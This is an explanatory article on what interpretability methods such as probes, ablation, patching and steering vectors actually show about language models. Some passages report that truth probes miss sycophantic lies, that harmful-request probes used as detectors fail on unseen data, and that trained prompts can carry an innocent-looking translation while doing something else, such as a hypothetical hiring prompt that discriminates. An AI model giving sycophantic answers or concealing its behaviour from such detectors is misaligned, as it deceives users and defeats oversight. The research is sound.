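# When a method that works is called interpretable: what has actually been explained

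## What "interpretable" can mean, and the five claims it runs together

Interpretability research studies how trained machine learning models arrive at their outputs. Most of these models are neural networks, which compute their outputs through long chains of arithmetic. An automatic training process, rather than a programmer, sets the constants in that arithmetic, called weights. Researchers have built many tools for studying the inside of a network. Some predict a property of the input from the network's internal numbers, some change those numbers to change the output, and some attach a short English description to one internal part. Researchers tend to call a success with any of these tools "interpretable", although each supports a different conclusion about the network.

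A language model is a network that produces text one word or word-piece at a time. In *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026) built a vector for formality in two open models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. They wrote 50 pairs of prompts, each with one formal and one informal version, recorded the numbers that the model's middle layer computed for each prompt, and averaged the differences. Adding this vector to that layer while the model writes is meant to make the text more formal, and a separate, ready-made classifier scores whether it does. Suppose the text does become more formal, a second, small classifier can tell formal prompts from informal ones from the layer's numbers along this vector, and the researcher labels the vector "formality". What has anyone learned about the model?

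The answer could be any of five claims.

| Claim | Applied to the formality vector | What bears on it |
|---|---|---|
| Decodable | A classifier can tell from the layer's numbers whether a text is formal | Accuracy on new texts, compared with a control |
| Controllable | Adding the vector makes the output more formal | Outputs with and without it, compared with other vectors |
| Accurately labelled | "Formality" is the right word for what the vector responds to or does, and "long words" or "business letters" would be wrong | Texts in which formality and its usual companions come apart |
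| Used by the model | The model itself depends on the vector when it writes formally | Outputs after removing it, or after swapping in its value from another text |
| Part of a known computation | Someone can say which earlier parts set its value, what later parts do with it and how the output follows | Correct predictions of what happens when each step changes |

"Interpretable" can cover all five claims because it never had a settled meaning. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, complained that papers called their models interpretable without saying in what sense. He separated transparency, which concerns how a model works, from post-hoc explanation, which may tell a user something helpful about a prediction without showing how the model reached it. Transparency could mean that a person can step through the whole calculation, that each part has an intuitive meaning,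 or that the training procedure is well understood. A linear model with thousands of inputs is hard to step through, even though its training procedure is well understood. Lipton recommended that anyone making a claim about interpretability first define the term.

Ten years later, the wording is still imprecise. In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) reviewed 186 claims from 50 papers and judged that readers could take roughly half of them to assert more than the experiments supported. In a typical case, researchers train a classifier to predict a property from a model's internal numbers, then report that the model "encodes" that property. The annotators had to judge how strong a verb like "encodes" is, so the figure measures word choice at least as much as error. Joshi and colleagues say that it does not make the papers' findings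 unreliable.

### Activations, directions and interventions

A network computes in layers. An activation is the list of numbers the network holds at one layer for one word of the input. Activations in real language models have thousands of entries, but three are enough to show how the claims differ.

In a transformer, the design behind current language models, each layer adds its output to the list of numbers it receives, and the running total is called the residual stream. Suppose the activation before some layer is (0, 0, 1). If the text is formal, this layer adds (4, 4, 0), which makes the stream (4, 4, 1), and if the text is informal, it adds nothing. Suppose also that the later layers depend only on the second number, so the model writes formally when that number is 4 and informally when it is 0. The first number also changes with formality, but it doesn't affect the later layers.

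A direction is a vector in the space of such lists, and researchers often propose that a particular direction represents a single concept. Subtracting the informal activation from the formal one gives (4, 4, 0), a toy version of Venkatesh and Kurapath's vector. A probe, which is a small classifier trained on activations, can multiply an activation by this vector entry by entry and add up the results. The total is 32 for formal text and 0 for informal text, so the probe separates the two perfectly. The same vector works as a steering vector, since adding it to (0, 0, 1) gives (4, 4, 1) and the model's output becomes formal. But the model never uses the first number, so the first 4 in the vector has no effect on its output, even though a probe restricted to that number would also score 100%.

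Ablation, which means removing a component or a direction to see what the model can no longer do, shows this. Setting the first number to zero leaves (0, 4, 1) and the text stays formal, but setting the second to zero leaves (4, 0, 1) and the text turns informal. An interchange intervention, also called activation patching, replaces part of the activation on one input with the value it takes on another. Copying the second number from the formal run into the informal run makes the output formal, while copying the first leaves it informal. The advantage over zeroing is that the network does produce the inserted value.

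Ablation and patching can both mislead when parts of a model are redundant. Suppose the later layers in the example instead respond to whichever of the first two numbers is larger. Zeroing either one then leaves the text formal, so someone who tried them one at a time would conclude that neither matters. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), a position paper on the field's statistics, lists this kind of redundancy as one reason ablations in real networks can fail to change behaviour. With patching, copying in either number makes the text formal, so each looks like the cause. Joshi and colleagues say a successful patch finds a sufficient "control handle" but leaves open whether the behaviour needs it.

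### How the claims come apart in real networks

A network that counts objects provides a close parallel to the idle first number. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, trained a vision transformer to count up to ten black squares and rectangles without mistakes. Such a network cuts the image into patches, each with its own activation, and combines the information for its answer in one extra position, the CLS token. In the final layers, probes on the patches that contain objects recovered the total count with over 90% accuracy. But when those activations were copied from a two-object image into the run on a one-object image, the network's answer was still one. Huang and Chang suggest that by that depth, attention, the operation that moves information between positions, has stopped carrying the count to the CLS token.

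The middle layers showed the reverse. Probes on object patches recovered the count poorly, but copying one square's activation from the two-object run into the same position in the one-object run changed the answer from one to two. So the network uses something in those patches, though it is unclear what. When the original image held four objects and the altered one held only the rectangle, copying in the rectangle and any two squares never brought the answer back to four, and Huang and Chang call their account of the mechanism preliminary. This is one small network on synthetic images, but it is enough to show that decodable information is not always used. It also shows that a network can use a part whose computation nobody has worked out.

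Being able to control a model's behavior is weaker evidence of how the model works than it seems. In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, Wang and Veitch (2025) repeated a well-known experiment on truthfulness in Alpaca-7B, a model with 1,024 attention heads (parallel sub-units that carry out attention). They used probes to pick the 16 heads whose activations best separated true answers from false ones. Adding a steering vector at those heads made the model's answers more truthful, while doing the same at 16 random heads often had no noticeable effect. Most readers would have concluded from these results alone that truthfulness is located in the chosen heads.

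Wang and Veitch then replaced the recipe with a search for the best possible edit at each location. At the 16 chosen heads, the best edit worked about as well as fine-tuning that was not limited to particular heads. At random heads, it often worked just as well. Of 24 single heads drawn at random, five matched the unrestricted fine-tuning, and none of those five had a high probe score. The chosen heads kept a slight advantage on multiple-choice questions, so they may be special in some way. But a strong enough edit can produce truthful answers from many places, so its success is very weak evidence of which parts the unedited model uses to answer truthfully. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) had already warned that a successful edit does not show that the edited component is necessary, or even that it is the best one to edit.

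The best vector for detecting a concept can also differ from the best one for controlling it. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) compared a family of directions for truthfulness and sentiment, and the best direction for detecting was not the best for steering in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) split a true/false probe into smaller features and ablated them. Ablating features chosen partly by how strongly they were active changed the model's behaviour 17.6% of the time, nearly three times as often as ablating the features most closely aligned with the probe.

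Labels also cause problems, starting with the word "feature". Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) point out in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* that researchers use it both for something inside the model, such as a direction, and for the property that the direction represents. A researcher who labels a vector "formality" is assigning that property to it, usually after reading the texts that activate the vector most strongly. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) objects that such examples indicate what a feature appears to represent but not what changing it will do downstream.

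*A Universal Vibe?* (2026) used features for informal register to steer a model in nine languages. About 90% of the completions stayed in the language they started in. Most of the rest switched to English, and this happened more often when the steering was towards informality. The paper attributes the switch to a general English bias in the model's output stage and argues that the change of register is real, which may well be right. Still, a user relying on the label "informal" would not expect the switch. A label can also miss a feature's function entirely. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) describes how a feature can direct attention from one position to another while matching no recognisable word on either the input or the output side.

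### Faithful and plausible explanations

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, call an explanation plausible if people find it convincing and faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its output. A label that reads well but misdescribes the model is plausible but not faithful. To show that a useful explanation can be unfaithful, they imagine a system that highlights the words a model supposedly relied on. It highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when the model is wrong. Users soon do better at their task because sensible-looking highlights accompany correct answers, but every highlight is false as an account of what the model relied on.

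Neither user performance nor human approval can therefore measure faithfulness. People who could judge by eye whether an explanation matched the model would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. Jacovi and Goldberg also think perfect faithfulness is impossible, since any explanation simplifies and will be wrong on some inputs. They would rather ask how faithful an explanation is, for which model and on which inputs.

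An explanation that matches a model's outputs may still misdescribe how the model computes them. Two programs that sort a list by different methods return the same results but share few intermediate steps. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) therefore distinguishes behavioural faithfulness, where the explanation and the model give the same outputs, from explanatory faithfulness, where the steps of the explanation also match the model's activations layer by layer. Only explanatory faithfulness supports a claim to know the computation.

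### Random controls and rival explanations

In 2009 a group of neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and ran a standard analysis, which found brain regions that predicted the emotions in the pictures. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* repeats the test with BERT, an older language model, with all its weights set at random. On 300 sentences from film reviews, a probe on this network still predicted with some success whether a review was positive. The network had learned nothing about sentiment, but random weights still turn different words into different numbers. A probe can reach high accuracy by memorising words, as *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) also notes.

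The method therefore also needs to be run on a random control, where there is nothing to find. The control may be an untrained network, a random direction or a set of meaningless labels, and only the margin over its score counts as evidence about what the model learned. In steering, the margin can be clear. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports that a learned direction for correctness in Qwen2-7B had an effect of 9.1 percentage points on held-out questions, against −0.8 for a random direction. The control also needs the same chance to succeed as the real candidate. Wang and Veitch's edits to random heads failed under the standard recipe but succeeded once each location got its best edit.

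Even if a learned direction works better than a random one, other directions may work just as well. In the toy model, (4, 4, 0), (0, 4, 0) and (−7, 4, 9) all steer equally well because the later layers use only the second number. Venkatesh and Kurapath generalize this. A small push of strength α along a vector v changes the output scores by roughly αJv, where the matrix J contains the sensitivity of each score to each entry of the activation. If Jw = 0 for some nonzero vector w, then J(v + w) = Jv, so we can't distinguish v + w from v by looking at the outputs.

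They tested this by adding random perpendicular vectors to the real formality vector. The formality scores shifted on average by 0.06 standard deviations in Llama and 0.15 in Qwen, both below 0.2, the usual bound for a negligible difference. This agrees with the random control above, since a direction that has no effect alone should have little effect when added to another. One result calls for caution, though, because two sentiment vectors that pointed in largely opposite directions also came out as equivalent, which is what we would see if neither had much effect.

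An explanation is identifiable when it is the only one that fits the evidence. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) counted the rival explanations for a network with two hidden layers of three neurons, trained to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network was small enough for them to try every sub-network, and they found 85 that computed XOR perfectly on their own. Each of these allowed, on average, more than 500 readings of its neurons as logic gates. They also started with two candidate algorithms and found 159 ways to map them onto the network that passed every interchange intervention, including some for each algorithm.

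Wider networks had still more explanations, while networks trained on several logic functions at once had fewer, so the number for a large language model is unknown. Méloux and colleagues leave open whether an explanation should have to be unique. An engineer who only wants to predict or change the output can use any of the 159 explanations, but someone who says the network computes XOR by one particular sequence of gates needs evidence against the others.

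## Probes: reading a property from activations

Probes are the usual evidence for the first of the five claims, that a property is decodable. To train one, a researcher runs labeled texts through the model, saves one activation per text, and fits the probe to predict the labels, while the model's weights stay fixed. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) uses a standard probe to separate true statements from false ones. The probe subtracts the average training activation μ from each activation h, multiplies the result entry by entry by a list of weights w, and adds up the products to get a score, s = w · (h − μ). The function σ(s) = 1/(1 + e^(−s)) turns the score into a probability that the statement is true.

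The toy network from the previous section has the activation (4, 4, 1) for formal text and (0, 0, 1) for informal text. The probe for formality first subtracts their average, (2, 2, 1). Its weights start at zero, so it initially gives every text a probability of 0.5. Training then adjusts the weights to move the probability towards 1 for formal texts and towards 0 for informal ones. At w = (0.5, 0.5, 0), the formal text scores 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 2 = 2, a probability of 0.88, and the informal text scores −2, a probability of 0.12. The weights (1, 0, 0), which use only the idle first number, give the same probabilities.

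Researchers test a probe on texts held out of its training. Some report accuracy, and others report AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen true statement gets a higher score than a randomly chosen false one. An AUROC of 1 is perfect, 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 0 means that the probe separates the two groups perfectly but scores every false statement above every true one.

### Did the probe learn the task by itself?

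A probe is itself a trained model, so a high score might reflect what the probe learned rather than what the network computed. To test for this, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, compared a real task with a random control task. The real task was to recover each word's part of speech, out of 45 possible tags, from the activations of ELMo, a 2018 language model. For the control task, they assigned each word in the vocabulary a random tag and kept it wherever the word appeared, so "cat" might count as a verb in every sentence. Because the tags are random, a probe can get them right only by recognising the word from its activation and memorising its tag. Hewitt and Liang defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

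| Probe | Real tags (%) | Random tags (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The large probe was a tenth of a point better than the linear one on the real tags and more than 20 points better on the random ones. On a second task, finding the word that each word grammatically depends on, the large probe did slightly better on the random version than on the real one. Using selectivity instead of accuracy could also change a conclusion about the network. ELMo's first layer gave higher accuracy than its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but the second gave higher selectivity (31.4 against 26.0), perhaps because words are easier to recognise from the first layer.

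A November 2026 survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, still presents selectivity as the way to check a probe, and researchers now adapt the random labels to the shortcut they want to rule out. For example, *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict which activations from a model's written reasoning would succeed when patched. Activations from early in the reasoning succeeded more often, so a probe could have scored well by recognising position alone. The control therefore shuffled the labels among activations at the same position. All 50 probes beat this control, by an average of 0.284 AUROC in one model and 0.263 in the other.

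Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, rejected the preference for simple probes. They asked how much information an activation R carries about a tag T. The standard measure is mutual information, I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R), where H(T) is the uncertainty about the tag before the activation is known and H(T | R) is the uncertainty that remains afterward. An imperfect probe leaves more uncertainty than necessary, so it underestimates the information, and the most accurate probe gives the best estimate, however complex it is. For English, the uncertainty about a word's part of speech was 3.61 bits. A deep probe on BERT's activations cut it to 0.23 bits. A probe on fastText, which gives each word the same vector in every sentence, cut it to 0.39 bits, so BERT's advantage was only 0.16 bits.

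On this view, a perfect probe would measure a fact about English and nothing about BERT, provided that different sentences always produce different activations. A network computes its activations from the sentence, so they can't hold more information about the tags than the sentence does, and in that case they hold exactly as much. Pimentel and colleagues accepted that a network might still make information easier to extract, but they knew of no good definition of "easier". The number of layers in the probe isn't a good measure, because a single hidden layer can represent any function if it is wide enough.

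Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measured how easily a probe can learn labels from activations by counting the bits needed to transmit the labels. The sender has the activations and the labels, while the receiver has only the activations. The sender transmits the first 0.1% of the labels uncompressed, and both sides train the same probe on them. They then use the probe's predictions to compress the next batch. A label to which the probe gives probability p takes −log₂ p bits, which is 1 bit at p = 0.5 but only about 0.015 at p = 0.99. Both sides retrain on everything sent so far and continue. Labels that follow a simple pattern soon take few bits, while random tags still take many because the probe has to memorise them word by word.

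On ELMo's first layer, a large probe scored 97.5% on the real tags and 91.9% on the random ones. That gap is modest, but the message took 96 kilobits for the real tags and 515 for the random ones. On ELMo's context-free word vectors, accuracy was higher for the random tags (96.3% against 93.7%), because a random tag never depends on the sentence. The message was still shorter for the real tags, at 173 kilobits against 302.

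Description length supplies the definition of ease that critics had said was missing, but the dispute stayed open, mainly because the parties wanted to know different things. A powerful probe is the right choice for finding out whether information is present at all. Hewitt and Liang wanted to know whether the network had made it accessible, which depends on what is supposed to access it. The obvious candidate is the network's own later layers, but neither a linear probe nor a short description length shows what those layers can extract. Later work mostly accepted this limitation. *Pareto Probing* (2020) treats accuracy and complexity as a trade-off instead of settling on one probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that its prompting method scored as the least selective probe, but another test in the same paper pointed the opposite way. The paper also questioned whether random labels isolate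 what the probe learns by itself. The same argument has since arisen over alignment maps, which match parts of an activation to the variables of an algorithm.

### Is it the property on the label?

A selective probe can still detect the wrong property. Poulis and colleagues trained probes on plain statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" and tested them on negated ones such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia". In layers 4 to 10 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the probes were almost perfect on plain statements but had an AUROC of about 0 on negated ones. A probe that detected whether the city and the country belong together would produce these results. In the middle layers, the same training produced probes that handled negation well, so a researcher who tested only one layer could have concluded either that the probes handle negation or that they fail on it.

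Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) ran a broader test on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*. They wrote true and false statements of five kinds: definitions, facts about the world, logical inferences, facts about fictional worlds and ethical judgements. Probes trained on one kind scored above 0.95 AUROC on new examples of that kind and did well on the other four. The probes scored only about 0.55 on sycophantic lies, where the model gives up its original answer to agree with a user who claims expertise, and did equally badly when the prompt told the model to pretend to be dishonest. The second failure is partly a matter of definition, because Ying and colleagues counted true statements as lies in that test, but the sycophancy result is hard to dismiss.

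A probe trained on all the datasets together did well on all of them. The model's activations therefore did separate sycophantic lies from honest answers, but training on narrower sets had not produced a direction that worked on all the datasets. Failure on new data is also ambiguous, since it may reflect the probe's training examples rather than a limit of the model.

Probes for harmful requests can fail even more badly. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes on activations from seven models, and every probe got more than 98% right on data like its training data. On HarmBench, an unseen collection of harmful requests, the probes caught between 0% and 31%. The researchers also rewrote harmful prompts to be harmless while keeping their form, changing "How to make a bomb" to "How to make a bread". One probe that had scored 99% on the original prompts recognised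 only 24% of the rewritten ones as harmless. A classifier that only counted words and short phrases, without access to the model, usually scored above 95% on data like the training data, so the probes' high scores there were weak evidence that they had learned to detect harmfulness.

*Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) found that probes for harmful requests, trained on one model, kept similar accuracy on later models derived from it. The probes also clearly beat word-based classifiers on prompts designed to defeat keyword matching. On an independent set, though, much of that advantage disappeared, and the probes flagged 29% to 42% of harmless prompts that merely sounded harmful. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) reports similar problems with long inputs and multi-turn conversations when developers deploy probes as detectors.

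### Does the model use it?

Even when a probe finds the right property, the network may not use it. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another. In one version of the training data, they kept only sentence pairs in the past tense, so that tense could not help with the task. They then probed the networks for tense on ordinary sentences, where guessing gives 50% accuracy. For one network design, the probe reached 82.8% after training on only the past tense and 82.9% after training on an equal amount of mixed data.

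Much of this came from word vectors that other researchers had trained on large amounts of text. When Ravichander and colleagues started from random word vectors, probe accuracy for the same design, trained on the full data, fell from 82.5% to 61.4%. So the tense information was once useful, in training the word vectors. A modern language model learns from text of every kind, so it is much harder to name a property that its training never rewarded. The experiment therefore doesn't show how often such a model's activations contain information that it has no use for.

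A more direct test is to remove the property and measure how much worse the model performs. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues did this with BERT's final activations in *Amnesic Probing* (2020). They trained a linear probe, deleted the directions it relied on, trained a new probe on what was left, and repeated this until no linear probe did noticeably better than always guessing the most common label. Then they had BERT predict words from the altered activations. As a control, they deleted the same number of random directions.

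| Property removed | Probe accuracy before removal (%) | Word prediction before (%) | After removal (%) | After random deletion (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 94.0 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| Coarse part of speech | 92.3 | 94.1 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Grammatical relation | 76.0 | 94.1 | 7.1 | 12.3 |

A probe could find the starts of phrases far more accurately than guessing, which gets 59%, but BERT predicted words just as well after that information was removed. Removing part of speech made its predictions much worse, while random deletion had little effect. Removing grammatical relations appeared to do the most damage, but that result is the least informative because the procedure deleted 738 of BERT's 768 dimensions, and random deletion was nearly as destructive. Across the six properties in the study, probe accuracy did not predict how much removing a property hurt BERT's predictions.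 Elazar and colleagues add that BERT may have used phrase boundaries in an earlier layer, so the first row shows only that the final prediction step doesn't need them.

As a shortcut, many researchers delete only the direction that the probe found. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) shows why this fails. Suppose that a probe on the toy network relies on the first number. Deleting that number disables the probe, but the text stays formal because the second number still carries information about formality, which a new probe would find at once. The result therefore doesn't show that the model can do without that information.

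Jiang trained small networks on tasks such as tracking whether a string of digits so far contains an odd number of 1s. On that task and a second one, deleting a single direction removed at most 4.9% of the networks' accuracy above chance. Deleting directions one after another, as Elazar and colleagues had done, removed between 78% and 98% in nine of the ten combinations of task and network, while deleting random directions removed at most 3.9%. So the networks depended on information that had seemed unused when only one direction was deleted. In one training run, however, the network still solved the task after the deletions had reduced a new linear probe almost to guessing. The method removes only what linear probes can find, and the network may have kept the information in a form they can't detect. The question of how powerful a probe should be therefore matters for removal tests too.

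### Steering without decoding

Researchers have come to expect that some directions detect a property well but control it poorly. Ying and colleagues found such a direction for truth in a smaller Llama model. It separated true from false in every domain, but steering along it slightly weakened the model's preference for correct answers. Steering along most domain-specific directions slightly strengthened that preference.

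In *Steerable but Not Decodable*, Nadaf (2026) expected more cases of this kind but mostly found the opposite. The study used function vectors, steering vectors that make a model perform a task. To build one for naming capitals, Nadaf recorded activations on prompts with 15 correct examples and on prompts with 15 incorrect ones, then took the difference between the two averages. Adding this difference to the residual stream should make the model name the capital without any examples in the prompt. To test decodability, Nadaf used the logit lens, which applies the model's output layer to activations from earlier layers, as if the computation had ended there. Decoding counts as successful if the right answer is among the ten most likely next tokens (words or word-pieces).

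Nadaf tested steering and the logit lens on 12 tasks in six models, counting a method as working if it exceeded 10% accuracy. Of the 72 combinations, both methods worked in 58 and neither in one. Steering alone worked in ten, and the logit lens alone in three, all three in Mistral models. For capitals in the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, steering reached 88% with its best prompt wording, while the lens did not exceed 5.6% at any layer.

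Nadaf proposes that the vector encodes an instruction rather than an answer. Steering worked best in layers 2 to 8, which leaves more than 20 layers to carry out an instruction such as "name the capital". An early activation could then contain what the model needs to produce "Paris" without containing "Paris" in a form the output layer can decode. When Nadaf applied the output layer to the vectors, even very effective ones mostly produced meaningless lists of tokens. If Nadaf is right, a researcher who looks only for decodable answers could miss a direction that controls the model's behaviour.

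The size of the gap is less certain. The main comparison applied the lens to activations without steering, when the model often would not have given the answer anyway. Nadaf also applied the lens to steered activations, and for capitals in Llama it still found the answer at most 7.8% of the time. That is suspiciously low, because at the last layer the lens gives the model's own next-token scores. The scoring rules may be responsible, because steering succeeded if the answer appeared anywhere in a short output, while the lens had to find the answer's first token immediately.

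Nadaf didn't train any probes. A probe might well have recovered the capital from activations where the logit lens failed, or at least identified which task the vector had set. The ten cases therefore show only that a vector can control an answer that the model's output layer can't decode, not that it can do so when the activations contain no decodable information.

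## Trained vectors and steering: changing the output without a unique cause

Even Nadaf's most effective steering vectors mostly gave nonsense when translated into text. A vector can also translate into readable text that is unrelated to its effect on the model. Khashabi, Lyu and colleagues constructed such cases in *Prompt Waywardness* (2021) using trained prompts, which are similar to steering vectors but enter the model before its first layer.

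A language model converts each token of its prompt into a vector, the token's embedding. In prompt tuning, researchers keep the model's weights fixed and train the prompt's embeddings directly, so the resulting vectors need not match any real words. They train the prompt p to minimise the average loss, which measures how far the model's answers are from the correct ones. To read p as text, they replace each vector with the token whose embedding has the highest dot product with it.

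Khashabi and colleagues added a penalty for straying from a text that they had picked beforehand, so that training minimised

loss(p) + γ‖p − e‖²/L,

where e contains the embeddings of the chosen text, L is its length in tokens and γ is the weight of the penalty. They trained prompts for five classification tasks in GPT-2 Large, using 62 texts unrelated to those tasks. Of these, 32 were instructions for other tasks and 30 were random samples from a large text collection.

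| Task | Accuracy without the penalty (%) | Accuracy with it (%) | Word overlap with the unrelated text (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, positive or negative | 92.4 | 91.9 | 98.1 |
| Film reviews, five grades | 50.3 | 49.3 | 94.2 |
| News topics | 88.1 | 87.3 | 97.4 |
| Subjective or objective sentences | 90.5 | 89.2 | 95.9 |
| Type of answer a question needs | 88.0 | 86.0 | 86.1 |

The penalty reduced accuracy by between 0.6% and 2.3% of its original value. One prompt sorted news stories with 89.2% accuracy, although its nearest text was an instruction to draw a conclusion from two facts. Another graded film reviews, although its nearest text was a line of computer code. Prompts tied to a correct description of their task did no better, losing 1.6% on average compared with 1.4% for prompts tied to unrelated texts.

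This is possible because each token is the nearest one to every point in some region of the embedding space. A vector can move within that region without changing the token it translates into, but the network's layers respond to its exact position. Larger models lost less accuracy, 0.2% at 1.5 billion parameters against 1.2% at 124 million. Prompts of only four tokens were too short to match the chosen text closely, and their overlap with it stayed below 60%.

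Khashabi and colleagues deliberately searched for misleading prompts, so their results don't show how often ordinary training produces one. The text also showed traces of the real task. In one film-review prompt, "passive sheep" became "terrible sheep", and accuracy rose from 51.2% to 53.6%. Still, anyone who can choose the text can make the prompt look harmless. They imagine a company that sells a trained prompt for ranking job applicants and shows customers its innocent translation, while the prompt discriminates against a minority.

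### Two ways to build a steering vector

A steering vector v enters at a middle layer, where it changes the activation h to h + αv. The number α sets the strength. The most common recipe, which also produced the formality vector in the first section, takes the difference between two average activations:

v = (1/n) Σ h(xᵢ⁺) − (1/n) Σ h(xᵢ⁻).

The prompts x⁺ have the property the researcher wants, and the prompts x⁻ lack it. *Where Steering Signals Come From* (2026) lists several variants, including the average over the positive prompts alone and the direction in which the differences vary most. None of these formulas uses the model's output. Researchers usually check the output afterwards, often by trying many layers and strengths and keeping the best.

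The second way is to train v by gradient descent, as in prompt tuning. If y is a response with the desired property, training looks for

v = argminᵥ −Σ log p(yᵢ | xᵢ, v),

where p(y | x, v) is the probability that the steered model gives to y. A variant uses pairs of responses and raises the probability of the wanted one relative to the unwanted one.

In the toy network from the first section, the two methods give different vectors. The difference of means is (4, 4, 0), although the later layers use only the second number. Gradient training starting from (0, 0, 0) ends at something like (0, 4, 0), with the first number still at zero because changing it doesn't reduce the loss. If training starts from a random vector, the first number keeps its random starting value, which has no effect on the output.

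### Why different vectors can steer alike

Venkatesh and Kurapath consider this ambiguity general. If J is the matrix of output sensitivities from the first section, adding a vector n with Jn = 0 to v does not change the output to first order. In the toy network, n changed only a number the network didn't use, but v can be ambiguous even when the model uses every number in an activation.

Suppose an activation has two numbers, a and b, and the model's formality score is a + b. Then J = (1, 1), and n = (1, −1) gives Jn = 1 − 1 = 0.

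| Vector | Change in the score | Cosine with v |
|---|---|---|
| v = (2, 0) | 2 | 1 |
| v + n = (3, −1) | 2 | 0.95 |
| v − 2n = (0, 2) | 2 | 0 |
| v − 3n = (−1, 3) | 2 | −0.32 |

The cosine between two vectors is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they point in opposite directions. Two vectors can have exactly the same effect even when they are perpendicular or point partly in opposite directions.

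The match is exact only because this score is linear. If we add 0.1(a − b)² to the score and start from the activation (0, 0), J is still (1, 1). At a strength of 0.1, v and v + n raise the new score by nearly the same amount, 0.204 and 0.216, but at full strength they raise it by 2.4 and 3.6. The argument is therefore most reliable for small pushes, although steering often needs large ones.

J also changes from prompt to prompt. If a second prompt has J = (1, 2), adding n lowers its score by 1, and only (0, 0) leaves the score unchanged on both prompts. Venkatesh and Kurapath reply that in real models the prompts share a large null space, the set of vectors that J turns into zero. They estimate that only 57 of 4,096 dimensions matter in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and 139 of 2,048 in Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct.

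These estimates are weak support because they measure how activations vary across 200 prompts, not J itself. Two hundred activations can vary in at most 199 dimensions, so the method could only return a small number. Adding a vector along a direction in which activations seldom vary may also have a large effect. J need not have a null space, since these models have more output scores than entries in an activation. It is plausible that a large set of vectors has almost no effect, but this still has to be tested.

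### Did the tested vectors steer at all?

Besides formality, Venkatesh and Kurapath tested politeness, sentiment, truthfulness and agreeableness. When they added random perpendicular vectors to v, most again shifted the scores by less than 0.2 standard deviations (Cohen's d). They also built vectors for the same trait by different methods, and the cosines between these vectors ranged from −0.54 to +0.32. As the table above shows, such vectors could have identical effects or no effect at all.

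The size of the perturbation relative to v matters, but the paper doesn't give the length of v. The added vector had length 1. If v also had length 1, the addition turned v by 45 degrees. If v had length 10, the addition turned v by less than 6 degrees, and it would be unsurprising that the text stayed the same.

In a comparison in the paper's appendix, vectors perpendicular to v and of the same length moved the next-token output scores about as much as v did, so they were not in the null space. Venkatesh and Kurapath emphasise that these shifts were 27% to 53% smaller than when a random vector replaced v. But replacing v removes its effect as well as adding a new one. If the two effects are unrelated and equally large, that alone makes the shift from a perpendicular vector 29% smaller than the shift from replacing v.

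The tests could still support the weaker claim that many different vectors have the same effect on formality while changing other things about the text. Venkatesh and Kurapath reasonably explain this by saying that a random push changes the scores of many words without consistently favouring formal ones. But this is evidence of equivalent steering only if v itself makes the text more formal.

An earlier version of the paper, which scored formality, politeness and humour with word lists, suggests that steering with v had little effect. Steering with a random perpendicular vector alone gave between 96% and 102% of the score that v gave. According to the theory, most of a random vector doesn't affect the output, so steering with one should give about the same score as no steering. If so, v also gave about the same score as no steering. Venkatesh and Kurapath had also predicted that scores from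 v and its perturbed version would be highly correlated, but the correlations were between −0.03 and 0.41. This result is weaker evidence than the first, because random sampling of the text would also lower the correlations.

Every test of a steering vector needs unsteered text as a comparison, because weak vectors are common. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* tried seven types of prompt for building the vectors. All seven had the intended effect on average, but the effect varied widely between inputs and was often the opposite of the one intended. *A Sober Look at Steering Vectors for LLMs* reports that many behaviours don't respond to steering at any layer or strength.

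Experiments on Qwen1.5-1.8B-Chat give better evidence that different vectors can have the same real effect. Researchers started with a vector that made the model answer in computer code. They then trained new vectors to produce the same activations eight layers later, keeping each perpendicular to all the earlier ones. Hundreds of these made the model write code. The squared cosines between any one direction and a set of mutually perpendicular vectors add up to at most 1, so the typical cosine for 800 such vectors can't exceed about 0.035. The vectors therefore probably didn't all work by containing a small component of a single "code" direction.

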